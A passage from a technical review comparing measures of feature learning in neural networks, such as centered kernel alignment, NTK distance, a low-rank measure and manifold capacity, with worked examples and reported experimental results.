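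Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, provide a model in which one can see the difference. Their network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and each coefficient is a hidden weight times an output weight (strictly, the difference of two such products, so that it can start at zero). After pretraining, they keep the hidden weights, reset the output weights to a value g and train everything on the second task. They prove that fine-tuning selects, among all coefficients that fit the new data, those with the smallest total penalty. The penalty on a coefficient z is

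q(z) = (s/4)(1 − √(1 + u²) + u·arcsinh u), with u = 2z/s,

and pretraining enters through the number s, which differs between inputs:

s = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)) + g².

Here β is the input's coefficient after pretraining, and c measures the overall size of the weights before pretraining. The number λ lies between −1 and 1 and is negative if the first layer started smaller than the last.

When s is large, the penalty is nearly proportional to z², which spreads the fit over many inputs, as lazy training does. When s is small, it is nearly proportional to the absolute value of z, which favours solutions that use few inputs, as rich training does. For c = 0.001, the table compares the penalty on a coefficient of 1 for an input with β = 1 and for an input that pretraining did not use. The last column shows the factor by which the penalty on the used input grows when its coefficient doubles,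 which would be 4 for a square and 2 for an absolute value.

| Starting weights | Input used in pretraining | Unused input | Growth on doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers equally small, g = 0 | 0.23 | 2.95 | 3.5 |
| First layer about 14 times smaller than the last, g = 0 | 2.15 | 5.26 | 2.3 |
| Both layers equally small, g = 10 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 4.0 |

In the first row, the network relies strongly on the inputs it learned to use in pretraining, but its training on them is almost lazy. In the second, it relies on them less strongly but can select a few of them. In the third, the large new output weights make training lazy and erase the effect of pretraining. Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes by whether fine-tuning is lazy or rich and whether its result depends on pretraining. Which regime generalizes best depends on how the two tasks overlap. A smaller first layer helps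 when the second task needs only some of the first task's features. Anguita and colleagues also found that these starting weights affected generalization in residual networks trained on images and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

"Lazy" in these regimes refers to the fine-tuning stage. A network that depends on pretraining and is fine-tuned lazily has learned features relative to its random initial weights, but almost none relative to its pretrained weights. The random weights are the right reference for asking whether training produced the features the model now uses, and the pretrained weights for asking what fine-tuning added. Yang and Hu's theorem that pretraining is useless in the kernel regime applies to networks that are lazy during pretraining, not to a model that learned its features first and was fine-tuned lazily afterwards. Their size estimates don't automatically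 carry over to fine-tuning either, because they rely on random initial weights that are unrelated to the data, and pretraining has already aligned the weights with the activations they act on.

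## Measuring change against the initial network

After choosing an initial network to compare with, researchers can measure change in the weights, activations, feature kernel or NTK. In the table, the subscript 0 marks the initial network and t the trained one. W is a weight matrix, and X is the matrix of a layer's activations, with one row for each of P inputs. F is the feature kernel, K is the NTK, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

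| Distance | Formula | What it takes to compute | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change | ‖W_t − W₀‖ / ‖W₀‖ | The two sets of weights, no data | Nothing |
| Activation change | ‖X_t − X₀‖ / ‖X₀‖ | One forward pass per input in each network | Changes that don't show on the chosen inputs |
| Feature-kernel change | ‖F_t − F₀‖ / ‖F₀‖ | The same passes, then a P × P table | Also rotations and permutations of neurons |
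| NTK distance | 1 − tr(K_tK₀) / (‖K_t‖‖K₀‖) | One gradient per input and output | Permutations of neurons, overall scale |

Measures of weight and activation change can pick up differences that don't affect the output. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Shuffling all the neurons of a wide tanh layer in this way gives a relative activation change of about 1.4, the same as replacing the layer with an unrelated random one. This is a bigger problem when comparing two separately trained networks than when comparing a network with its initial state, because gradient descent changes each neuron gradually, and the natural match for a trained neuron is the same neuron at initialization.

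Weight change also depends on depth. Atanasov and colleagues found that each layer's weights in an L-layer convolutional network moved in proportion to γ^(1/L) under all three matrix norms they tried. The weights of the one-unit-per-layer network described earlier grow in the same way when γ is large (a small output and rich training). The same increase in γ therefore multiplies the weight change by a smaller factor in a deeper network. Neuroscientists can't use weight change as a measure because they can't yet track changes in synapses precisely, as *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* points out.

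Of the four, the NTK takes by far the most computation to compare. For 1,000 images, ten classes and a network with ten million parameters, it requires 10,000 gradients, which together contain 100 billion numbers. A layer with 500 neurons has only 500,000 activations on the same images.

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues used the NTK distance in the table to compare different moments in the training of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The NTK changed very fast for two or three epochs (passes through the training data), then slowly and steadily. The same happened at a constant learning rate, so the usual cuts in learning rate don't explain the slowdown. The share of ReLU units that switch on or off between two moments, which takes less compute to measure, followed a similar course.

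Fort and colleagues separately tested whether the early change was useful, which the distance doesn't show. They trained a network normally, then replaced it with its linear approximation at that point and trained only the approximation. When they switched after three or four epochs, the error was at most a third of the initial NTK's. When they switched after 30 to 90 epochs, the approximation did about as well as a network trained normally for all 200 epochs.

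### Centered kernel alignment

The most popular measure for comparing hidden layers is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for this purpose. It takes four steps:

1. Run the same P inputs through both networks and compute a kernel for each, K and L, usually the feature kernel.
2. Center the activations by subtracting each neuron's average over the inputs. This turns K into HKH, where H = I − 11ᵀ/P and 1 is a column of ones.
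3. Multiply the two centered tables entry by entry and add up the products, which gives tr(KHLH). Divided by (P − 1)², this is a known measure of statistical dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion.
4. Divide by the size of each centered table, so that the overall scale drops out:

CKA(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH)).

The result is the cosine of the angle between the two centered tables, each treated as one long list of numbers. It is 1 if the centered tables are proportional. Fort and colleagues' NTK distance is 1 minus the same cosine, computed without centering.

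For ordinary inner products, the same score equals ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖‖YᵀY‖), where X and Y are the centered activations. With 10,000 inputs and 500 neurons, computing it this way uses matrices of 250,000 entries instead of 100 million.

Rotating a representation, reordering its neurons or multiplying it by a constant leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching the representation in only some directions changes CKA. Earlier measures based on canonical correlation, which finds matching directions in two representations, were unaffected by such stretching as well as by the other changes. The rationale was that the next layer can undo any invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues prove that these measures can't distinguish between wide layers. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the inputs' activation vectors are linearly independent, an invertible map can turn its activations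 into those of any other such layer, so the measures give all these layers the same score.

They also argue that the size of a direction matters, because gradient descent learns along large directions first. In their experiments, CKA matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different random weights, which the older measures failed to do.

### Four inputs and two patterns

Suppose four photographs of cats and dogs have the labels y = (+, +, −, −), and the initial kernel is the identity I, so different photographs have zero similarity. Training adds yyᵀ to the kernel, which makes photographs of the same animal similar. Centering turns I into H and leaves yyᵀ unchanged because the labels sum to zero. The sums in the formula are tr(HH) = 3, tr(H(H + yyᵀ)) = 7 and tr((H + yyᵀ)²) = 27, so CKA with the initial kernel is 7/√(3 × 27) = 7/9, or 0.78.

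Suppose that training adds zzᵀ instead, where z = (+, −, +, −) records whether each photograph was taken indoors. The same calculation gives the same score. The table also shows what happens if training only triples the kernel.

| Kernel | Relative change | CKA with the initial kernel | CKA with the label kernel yyᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (before training) | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| I + yyᵀ | 2 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
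| I + zzᵀ | 2 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| 3I | 2 | 1 | 0.58 |

Relative change doesn't distinguish between the three trained kernels. CKA with the initial kernel shows that the last one was only rescaled, but it is the same whether training grouped the photographs by animal or by setting. Only the comparison with the labels distinguishes these two cases.

The example also shows why centering matters. Suppose every entry of both kernels is larger by 10, as can happen with ReLU activations because they are never negative. Without centering, the similarity between I and I + yyᵀ would be 0.995 instead of 0.78. With centering, the added constant has no effect.

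CKA is also a poor measure of small changes. Adding 0.1yyᵀ to the identity lowers it to 0.986, and adding 0.01yyᵀ lowers it only to 0.9998. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a paper on how instructions affect language models, proves that 1 − CKA shrinks with the square of the change in the activations. A CKA that rounds to 1.00 therefore can't show that a network was lazy, and relative change is a better measure for such small changes.

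*The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) reports a similar problem in trained networks. Its experiments varied the output scale and the amount of training data, and compared the initial and final NTKs. The raw size of the change mostly reflected how far the parameters had moved. The normalized change and CKA stayed "remarkably flat" over the whole range. The paper instead used the alignment of the final NTK with the target function, which captured feature learning better.

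Alignment with the labels also has weaknesses. It can be high before training if the classes are already well separated, so a researcher should report how much it rose as well as its final value. It would also rise if a network memorized random labels, because yyᵀ is computed from the labels the network was given. A kernel that groups the photographs by both animal and setting scores lower than one that groups them by animal alone, although the first kernel would be more useful for a second task.

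### Changing CKA without changing the answers

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied how far CKA can change while a network's predictions stay the same. Their main theorem compares a set of centered activation vectors with a copy in which some of the vectors have moved together. Let ρ ≤ 1/2 be the share of vectors in a subset S, and move all the others a distance c in one direction. As c grows, CKA between the two sets approaches

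ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √D,

where D is the effective number of dimensions the vectors occupy. Since centering removes any shift common to all vectors, moving the others one way is equivalent to moving S the opposite way. S can even be a single image. With 10,000 images and D = 100, moving one typical image far enough lowers CKA to about 0.001, although the other 9,999 haven't moved.

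Davari and colleagues tried this on the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the representations of one class away from the others without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to almost zero, yet the same linear classifier was more than 90% accurate on both versions. Moving the representation of a single image also lowered CKA, but only when it moved very far.

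They then retrained a network to preserve its outputs while giving its layers chosen CKA scores with one another. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.4% when they made the first and last layers as similar as possible, and by the same amount when they made all layers as dissimilar as possible. They could also make the chart of scores resemble a Christmas tree. They found that the retraining had made all the layers similar by moving a group of images from one class away from the rest, much as in the theorem.

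Ordinary training doesn't optimize for a CKA score, so these networks don't show how often CKA misleads in practice. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the transformations may not occur in many applications. CKA's sensitivity to outliers is more worrying because it occurs naturally. They cite Nguyen and colleagues, who traced the high similarity between late layers of very large networks to a few dominant images.

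### Testing measures against behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether measures respond to changes that affect what a representation can be used for. They deleted principal components, the directions in which the activations vary, from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to distinguish positive sentences from negative ones. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

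CKA detected the change only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). They compared CKA with an older measure, the *orthogonal Procrustes distance*, which rotates one representation to match the other as closely as possible and sums the remaining squared differences. The Procrustes distance detected the change after they had deleted about 85% of the components, when accuracy was 70%.

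CKA misses these losses because it squares the variances. Suppose a layer has two directions with variances 100 and 1, and the direction with variance 1 disappears. CKA falls by only 0.00005, while the Procrustes distance is about 0.01 when the representations are scaled to the same size. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) also attributes CKA's emphasis on high-variance directions to this squaring. CKA could therefore show almost no change in a network that learned a useful but low-variance feature.

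Ding and colleagues also ranked pairs of representations by distance and by difference in accuracy, and correlated the two rankings. The last column is for a weighted version of canonical correlation.

| What varied, and the accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer; probe on question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components; sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
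| Fine-tuning seed; unusual sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds; sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes was the most consistent measure, but none was best everywhere, and all of them failed in the last row. A later benchmark, *ReSi* (2024), tests measures against differences in predictions and on groups of models built to be similar or different. None of the more than 20 measures it tested was consistently the best, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023).

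### Rich and lazy networks that look alike

CKA and Procrustes both compare where inputs land in activation space. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, argue that this can hide differences in how networks compute. Their method instead compares *intrinsic* geometry, meaning distances measured along the surface that the inputs form in that space. A flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up have the same intrinsic geometry, but CKA and Procrustes would rate them as very different.

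Suppose the inputs lie on a two-dimensional surface, and let J(p) describe how the hidden activations change when the input moves slightly from point p. The matrix G(p) = J(p)ᵀJ(p) then gives the length, in activation space, of any small step from p. To compare two networks at p, one finds how much more the first stretches a step than the second, and how this ratio varies with direction. If λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest squared ratios, the distance at p is

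1 − √(λ_min / λ_max).

For example, if steps in one direction are twice as long in the first network as in the second, and steps in the other direction are the same length in both, the distance is 1 − √(1/4) = 0.5. *Metric similarity analysis* (MSA) averages this distance over the surface.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino trained networks with one hidden layer of tanh units to divide a square into classes, using small initial weights for the rich networks and large ones for the lazy networks. The rich and lazy networks were almost identical under Procrustes, and the other standard measures showed only minimal differences. Under MSA, they were much less similar than two networks trained in the same regime from different seeds. The rich networks had moved points towards the class centres and stretched the surface near the boundaries, while the lazy networks had stayed close to their random initialization.

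Networks that differ in this way can also generalize differently. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) trained networks on pairs of angles, where the label depended on whether exactly one angle lay in a given half of its circle. They left a block of angle pairs out of training, and only the rich networks classified that block correctly. The rich networks' hidden surface curved sharply and regularly near the class centres, while the lazy networks' surface was mostly flat, with small random bumps.

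This is good evidence that a high score on a standard measure doesn't establish that a network was lazy. But both experiments used small networks and artificial inputs. MSA also requires the network's derivatives and a known input surface, whereas CKA needs only the activations for a sample of inputs. For photographs, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino suggest applying MSA to low-dimensional slices, such as blends of a few images.

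MSA's formula also makes it insensitive to uniform stretching. If one network stretches the surface around a point tenfold in every direction, the ratios there are all equal and the distance is zero. Like CKA, MSA doesn't use the labels, so the link between the change and the task came from the separate maps of where the surface had stretched.

### Comparing widths, layers and architectures

A CKA score depends on the number of neurons and inputs, even when two representations have nothing in common. For two unrelated random layers of width n, compared on P inputs, the expected score is roughly n/(n + P). With 1,000 inputs, it is 0.09 at width 100, 0.5 at width 1,000 and 0.91 at width 10,000. The score rises with width because a wide random layer makes all inputs almost equally dissimilar, so both kernels are close to the identity.

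A network could therefore replace all its features and still score 0.91 against its initial state. Measured similarity to the initial network would also increase with width, even if training changed every network equally. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias. A simple precaution is to use many more inputs than neurons and to report the score of an unrelated random layer of the same width as a baseline. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that CKA with ordinary inner products stabilized at about 10,000 ImageNet images, while a version that emphasizes close neighbours needed 30,000.

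Irrelevant activity can make CKA low even when two representations contain the same information about the task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two representations that are identical except that one also contains strong random noise in many dimensions. If the shared part has k dimensions, CKA over P inputs is at most about √(k/P), which is 0.1 for k = 10 and P = 1,000.

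Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one that had memorized random labels and with an untrained one. The filters in the early layers looked completely different across the three networks, and linear probes showed that those layers weren't equally useful, yet their CKA was high. A high CKA score therefore doesn't mean that training barely changed a layer. The researchers also retrained image networks two, four and five times the usual width until their charts of CKA between layers resembled the thin network's. Accuracy stayed between 93.2% and 94.1%, so the patterns that earlier work had associated with wide networks weren't necessary for their performance.

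Architectures also start from different kernels, so the same change can produce different scores. In the example with four photographs, adding yyᵀ to the identity lowered CKA with the initial kernel to 0.78. If another architecture's initial kernel were already I + yyᵀ, adding yyᵀ again would lower CKA only to 0.99. The second architecture would appear to have learned far less by this score, although training added yyᵀ to both kernels.

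## Measures that look at the trained representation itself

Two recent proposals score the trained representation directly, so the result doesn't depend on where the network started. The low-rank measure of Nam and colleagues compares the last hidden activations with the network's outputs. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* adapts *manifold capacity*, the neuroscience measure of class separability mentioned earlier, to feature learning.

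### The low-rank measure

In the rich regime, gradient descent tends to build only as many features as the outputs need. Theorists have shown this mainly for linear networks. A network that sorts images into C classes has C outputs, so its last hidden layer needs only C independent features, even if that layer has hundreds of units. In a lazy network, the last layer combines many weak features that were present from the start.

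Nam and colleagues turn this into a score by comparing two kernels on the same inputs. One is the feature kernel of the last hidden layer. The other is the projection onto the learned outputs, which keeps any weighted sum of the outputs and removes everything else. The score is

D = 1 − CKA(feature kernel, projection onto the outputs),

so 0 is the richest value and 1 the laziest. The formula doesn't contain the labels, the accuracy or the initial network.

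With ten classes, for example, CKA's centering removes the constant function and leaves nine output directions. If the centered activations vary equally in d directions that include those nine, CKA is √(9/d). The score, 1 − CKA, is then 0 for d = 9, 0.5 for d = 36 and 0.9 for d = 900. In this case, a score of 0.5 means that the features are spread evenly over four times as many directions as the outputs need.

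The score does not depend on accuracy, as the example with four photographs shows. If the network outputs the correct animal labels y and its kernel is I + yyᵀ, the score is 0.04. If it instead outputs the indoor–outdoor pattern z and its kernel is I + zzᵀ, the score is still 0.04, although half of its answers are wrong.

In practice, Nam and colleagues replace the projection with the inner products between the outputs for different inputs, so the calculation needs one forward pass per input and takes less than a minute on a laptop. The replacement also means that when a network exactly fits the labels of equally sized classes, its score on the training set is 1 minus the kernel's alignment with the labels. The two measures differ only where the outputs differ from the labels, for example early in training or on test images that the network gets wrong.

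### Why neural collapse scores zero

Classifiers trained long after they fit their data often reach *neural collapse*, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. All examples of a class then have nearly the same last-layer activations, and the class means are equally far apart. The last layer's weights also line up with the class means, and the network in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

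Nam and colleagues prove that a score of 0 implies the collapse within classes and the equal spread. They assume classes of equal size and a perfect fit, where output fᵢ is 1 for examples of class i and 0 for all others.

If D = 0, every activation must be a weighted sum of the outputs and a constant. The outputs are the same for all examples of a class, so the activations collapse to a single point within each class.

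For the spread, let μᵢ be the mean activation vector of class i and μ the overall mean. Define gᵢ(x) = C·fᵢ(x) − 1, which is C − 1 on class i and −1 elsewhere. The average of h(x)gᵢ(x) over all examples is μᵢ − μ, so applying the kernel to gᵢ gives the function h(x′)·(μᵢ − μ). A projection onto the outputs can only multiply gᵢ by a constant a, and therefore

h(x′)·(μᵢ − μ) = a·gᵢ(x′).

The right-hand side averages to zero over all x′. Taking the average over class j then gives

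(μⱼ − μ)·(μᵢ − μ) = a(C − 1) if i = j, and −a otherwise.

The centered class means all have the same length, and with C classes the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1). The means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, and with ten classes, any two means are about 96 degrees apart.

The low-rank measure also applies to tasks without classes, which neural collapse doesn't cover. Nam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to output the value of a handwritten digit as a single number. The trained network had two significant features, one of them constant, whereas the same network trained to choose between ten classes had ten.

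### How the low-rank measure did in tests

In one test, Nam and colleagues trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits with a learning rate so small that weight decay caused nearly all the change in the weights. After 200 epochs the weights were almost zero and accuracy was still about 10%, the same as guessing. The neural-collapse ratio in the table is the variation within classes divided by the variation between them.

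| Measure | Before | After | Apparent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA with the initial kernel | 1.0 | 0.20 | Richer |
| Sum of squared parameters | 3,100 | 0.00002 | Richer |
| Neural-collapse ratio | 120,000 | less than 10⁻¹² | Richer |
| Low-rank measure | 0.59 | 1.0 | Lazier |

Only the low-rank measure did not indicate richness where there was no learning. Uniform rescaling does not change CKA, so the decay must also have changed the kernel's shape, perhaps because it affected weights and biases differently.

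A second test divided the targets by a constant. A network needs to change less to fit smaller targets, so dividing by a larger constant should make training lazier, as a larger output scale does. All three networks fitted their training data.

| Targets divided by | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 92.7% | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| Low-rank measure | 0.049 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| CKA with the initial kernel | 0.068 | 0.041 | 0.052 |
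| Neural-collapse ratio | 23,000 | 3,200 | 810 |

The low-rank measure rises with the constant, CKA with the initial kernel shows no trend, and the neural-collapse ratio moves the wrong way. Nam and colleagues conclude that their measure is more robust. But the CKA scores also cast doubt on whether the supposedly lazy network was lazy. A lazy network's kernel should still resemble its initial kernel, with a CKA near 1, and this one scored 0.052. The networks were trained with Adam, which removes the gradient's scale from its updates, so small targets need not keep the parameters close to their starting point. The measure ranked the networks by target size, but none of them was lazy in the sense of keeping its activations close to their initial values.

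The table shows some of the other comparisons. Every network in it had fitted at least 99.5% of its training examples.

| Network and task | Condition | Test accuracy | Low-rank measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, division modulo 97 | Before grokking (step 200) | 5.2% | 0.51 |
| | After grokking (step 3,000) | 99.8% | 0.11 |
| Convolutional network, digits | Only the last layer trained | 96.8% | 0.51 |
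| | All layers trained | 99.1% | 0.043 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Without batch normalization | 21.7% | 0.66 |
| | With batch normalization | 72.0% | 0.073 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected network | 55.4% | 0.48 |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.8% | 0.026 |

The convolutional network gives the clearest evidence. Training only the last layer is lazy under every definition, and its score is well separated from that of full training, although the two accuracies are close.

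The VGG-16 experiment gave a new result about batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and variance within every batch. The last hidden layer had about 100 significant directions, one for each class, when the network used batch normalization. Without it, the eigenvalues of the feature kernel fell off slowly and the outputs depended on many more of the 4,096 units. Nam and colleagues suggest that batch normalization helps by making training rich. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the network without batch normalization got only 21.7% of test images right and may have trained badly, which could explain both its score and its accuracy.

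The score also varied between networks that were all fairly rich. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, learning rates of 0.005, 0.05 and 0.2 gave scores of 0.053, 0.025 and 0.039, and the middle rate gave the best accuracy. On CIFAR-10, strong weight decay lowered the score from 0.05 to 0.003. The score was already low at 0.05, so weight decay can't be the main cause of the low rank.

### What the low-rank measure assumes

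The measure covers only the last hidden layer. Activations in earlier layers pass through further nonlinear layers, so comparing them linearly with the outputs is less meaningful. Low rank in an early layer may also be a bad sign. When Nam and colleagues trained a network one layer at a time, each with its own temporary classifier, the features collapsed as early as the second layer and then stopped improving. The network performed worse than one trained as a whole.

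It also requires balanced targets, meaning outputs of equal size that are unrelated to one another. Suppose a network has two unrelated outputs with mean zero, one four times as large as the other. The factor of four can come from the features, the last layer's weights or both.

| Source of the factor of four | Relative size of the two features | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer weights only | 1 and 1 | 0 |
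| Half from each (a factor of two) | 2 and 1 | 0.14 |
| Features only | 4 and 1 | 0.25 |

All three networks compute the same function from two features, and the amount of weight decay can determine which one training produces. Nam and colleagues leave unbalanced targets to future work.

The most debatable assumption is that rich training means low rank. A network that learned hundreds of useful features for ten classes would score as lazy. The measure also can detect little when outputs outnumber hidden units. For example, a language model may choose between 50,000 tokens with a last hidden layer of 1,000 units, so its outputs can span everything the layer represents.

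A low score also doesn't show when the features appeared. Suppose engineers train a classifier until it collapses, then reset its last layer and retrain only that layer on the same classes. During the second stage, the model is exactly linear in the weights being trained, yet its score ends near 0. So the score describes the state of a representation better than it describes the training dynamics that Nam and colleagues designed it to measure.

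### Manifold capacity

The low-rank measure doesn't use the labels, so it can't show whether the features suit the task. Manifold capacity uses the labels to group activation vectors by class. The vectors for all images of cats, for example, form a cloud in activation space, which neuroscientists call a manifold. The idea is that useful features make the clouds of different classes easier to separate.

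The definition relies on random projections. For P classes and a layer with N units:

1. Collect the activation vectors of each class, and count every weighted average of them as part of its cloud.
2. Project all the clouds onto a random n-dimensional subspace.
3. Divide the classes at random into two groups.
4. Check whether a flat boundary through the origin separates the groups, with every cloud entirely on its own side.

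Let pₙ be the probability that the check succeeds. The *critical dimension* is

N_crit = Σₙ (1 − pₙ), for n from 1 to N,

which is roughly the dimension at which success becomes more likely than failure. The capacity is P/N_crit. If ten classes need about 20 dimensions, the capacity is 0.5. If training makes the clouds compact enough that 8 dimensions suffice, it rises to 1.25. For comparison, if each class were a single point and there were many classes, the capacity would be about 2, by a theorem that Cover proved in 1965.

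Because capacity is computed from random projections, it measures average separability rather than the best possible separation. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two oval clouds of points in a plane. Suppose their centers lie at −2 and +2 on the horizontal axis and each has a horizontal spread of 1. A vertical boundary classifies 97.7% of the points correctly whatever the vertical spread, but the accuracy after projecting the points onto a diagonal line depends heavily on the vertical spread.

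| Vertical spread | Best boundary | After projection onto a diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 92.1% |
| 10 | 97.7% | 57.9% |

Chou and colleagues argue that average separability matters because a readout trained on limited data may not find the best direction, and because several readouts may use the same representation. This is a good reason to prefer capacity when the features will be used for other purposes, but a weaker one for the network's own task, since training has already fitted the last layer to it.

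Projecting the clouds thousands of times would be slow, so researchers use a formula that gives nearly the same number. They draw a random vector and find the nearest vector that classifies every point correctly. The average squared distance between the two is the critical dimension. When a representation separates the clouds well, a random vector needs only a small correction to classify every point correctly.

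Capacity is defined only if a flat boundary can separate the clouds in the full space, so researchers use small samples. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* uses 50 images per class in its CIFAR-10 experiments, and Chou and colleagues use 30 examples per class in theirs. A larger sample can only enlarge the clouds, so comparisons should use the same number of examples per class.

### What one gradient step does to capacity

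*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* proves that, in a two-layer network trained for one gradient step, capacity after the step increases with the learning rate, and test accuracy increases with capacity. The step updates only the hidden-layer weights, and the last layer is random and fixed. The inputs are Gaussian, and the probability that a label is +1 rather than −1 depends only on the input's component along a hidden direction. The result holds in the limit where the width, the input dimension and the number of examples grow in proportion.

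The step moves all hidden weights along the single vector s, the average of yx over the examples, as described earlier for single-index functions. Let τ² be the share of the variance of β·x that a linear readout of the activations can't recover. A larger learning rate makes τ² smaller, but if c is the cosine between s and β, even an arbitrarily large step can remove at most a fraction c² of the initial τ². In the earlier case with ten times as many examples as inputs, c was 0.91, so the step could remove at most 83% of the initial τ².

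However, the theorem's version of capacity counts how many individual examples per hidden unit a flat boundary can classify with their actual labels, whereas the experiments use clouds and random groupings. The theorem's capacity is 2 if the activations carry no information about the labels, and it grows as the labels become easier to read, so a link between it and accuracy is unsurprising. The theorem supports the idea that a larger step makes the task easier for a linear readout, but it doesn't directly cover the measure used on trained networks.

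### Capacity against weight change and label alignment

*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* bases its main comparison on two-layer networks with 1,500 hidden units, trained on 100 Gaussian clouds of 15 points each. Each cloud had a random label of +1 or −1, the last layer stayed fixed, and the output scale varied by a factor of 128. Capacity distinguished the settings better than accuracy, weight change or the label alignment of either kernel. Capacity also rose more when training was richer in VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

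Chou and colleagues repeated the two-layer experiment with five output scales. The critical dimension correctly ranked all five networks throughout training, from lowest for the richest to highest for the least rich. Test accuracy was almost the same in all of them. Weight change and the NTK's alignment with the labels tracked some differences early on but later gave wrong rankings. The feature kernel's alignment with the labels was wrong in some regimes from the start.

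The design of the task may explain part of this. The labels divide the 100 clouds into just two groups, and label alignment measures only how well the kernel reflects that division. Capacity averages over many random divisions, so it also rises when each cloud becomes more compact or moves away from the others. Once a network has fitted its labels, the low-rank measure equals 1 minus the same label alignment, so it could give the same wrong orderings. Neither paper compared the low-rank measure with capacity.

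Label alignment can also give misleading results because of the initial features. A second experiment fixed the output scale and varied the number of dimensions in the clouds, which made the initial representation better or worse for the task. Capacity ranked the initial representations correctly, but label alignment ranked them in the wrong order.

### Radius and dimension

Two properties of the clouds largely determine the capacity:

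capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D,

where the radius R is a cloud's spread relative to the distance of its center from the origin, and D is the effective number of directions in which it varies. With R = 1 and D = 8, the capacity is 0.25. Halving the radius raises it to 0.63, and halving the dimension raises it to 0.5. A network can even let the radius grow if the dimension falls enough. With R = 1.2 and D = 4, the capacity is 0.42.

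*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* reports changes in two-layer networks that a single number for richness would not distinguish. As training went from lazy to moderately rich, both radius and dimension shrank. In still richer training, both shrank at first, and then the radius grew again while the dimension kept falling. In networks whose inputs were already well organized, it was mainly the radius that shrank.

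Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, learned simple tasks from neuroscience, such as deciding which of two noisy signals is stronger. The networks had 300 hidden units, and their initial recurrent weight matrices had the same overall size but different ranks. Earlier work had found that weights change more in networks that start with low rank, and had called their training richer. Capacity also rose more in the low-rank networks, but only because it started lower, and all the networks ended with about the same capacity.

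The low-rank networks caught up with the high-rank networks in capacity, though they ended with a larger radius and a smaller dimension. A measure of change alone would wrongly suggest that they had learned better features, so capacity is most informative when researchers report both its final level and how much it rose.

### Critical dimension during grokking

Chou and colleagues used the critical dimension to test the idea that grokking is a move from lazy to rich training. If the features stayed fixed until the network began to generalize, the critical dimension should stay level and then drop. They trained fully connected networks and transformers on modular addition, combining permutations of five objects, and finding the parity of 3 hidden bits among 40.

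The critical dimension fell gradually in every case. On training examples, about 20% to 80% of the total fall came before test accuracy began to rise. On test examples, the share was about 5% to 50%. This is good evidence against completely fixed features. It is weaker evidence against a milder version of the lazy-to-rich account, because at the low end of 5%, nearly all of the fall on test examples came later.

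Nam and colleagues used grokking as a known lazy-to-rich transition and counted the fall from 0.51 to 0.11 as support for their measure. Those two values come from steps 200 and 3,000, so they fit either a sudden or a gradual change. If the transition itself is in dispute, it can't serve as a firm check of the measure.

The critical dimension can also show a representation getting worse. In a known example of grokking, a network was trained on only 1,000 images of handwritten digits, starting from weights several times their usual size. Before test accuracy rose, the critical dimension increased and a linear probe on the last hidden layer became less accurate. Both effects disappeared with ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images.

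### Is the output scale a fair test?

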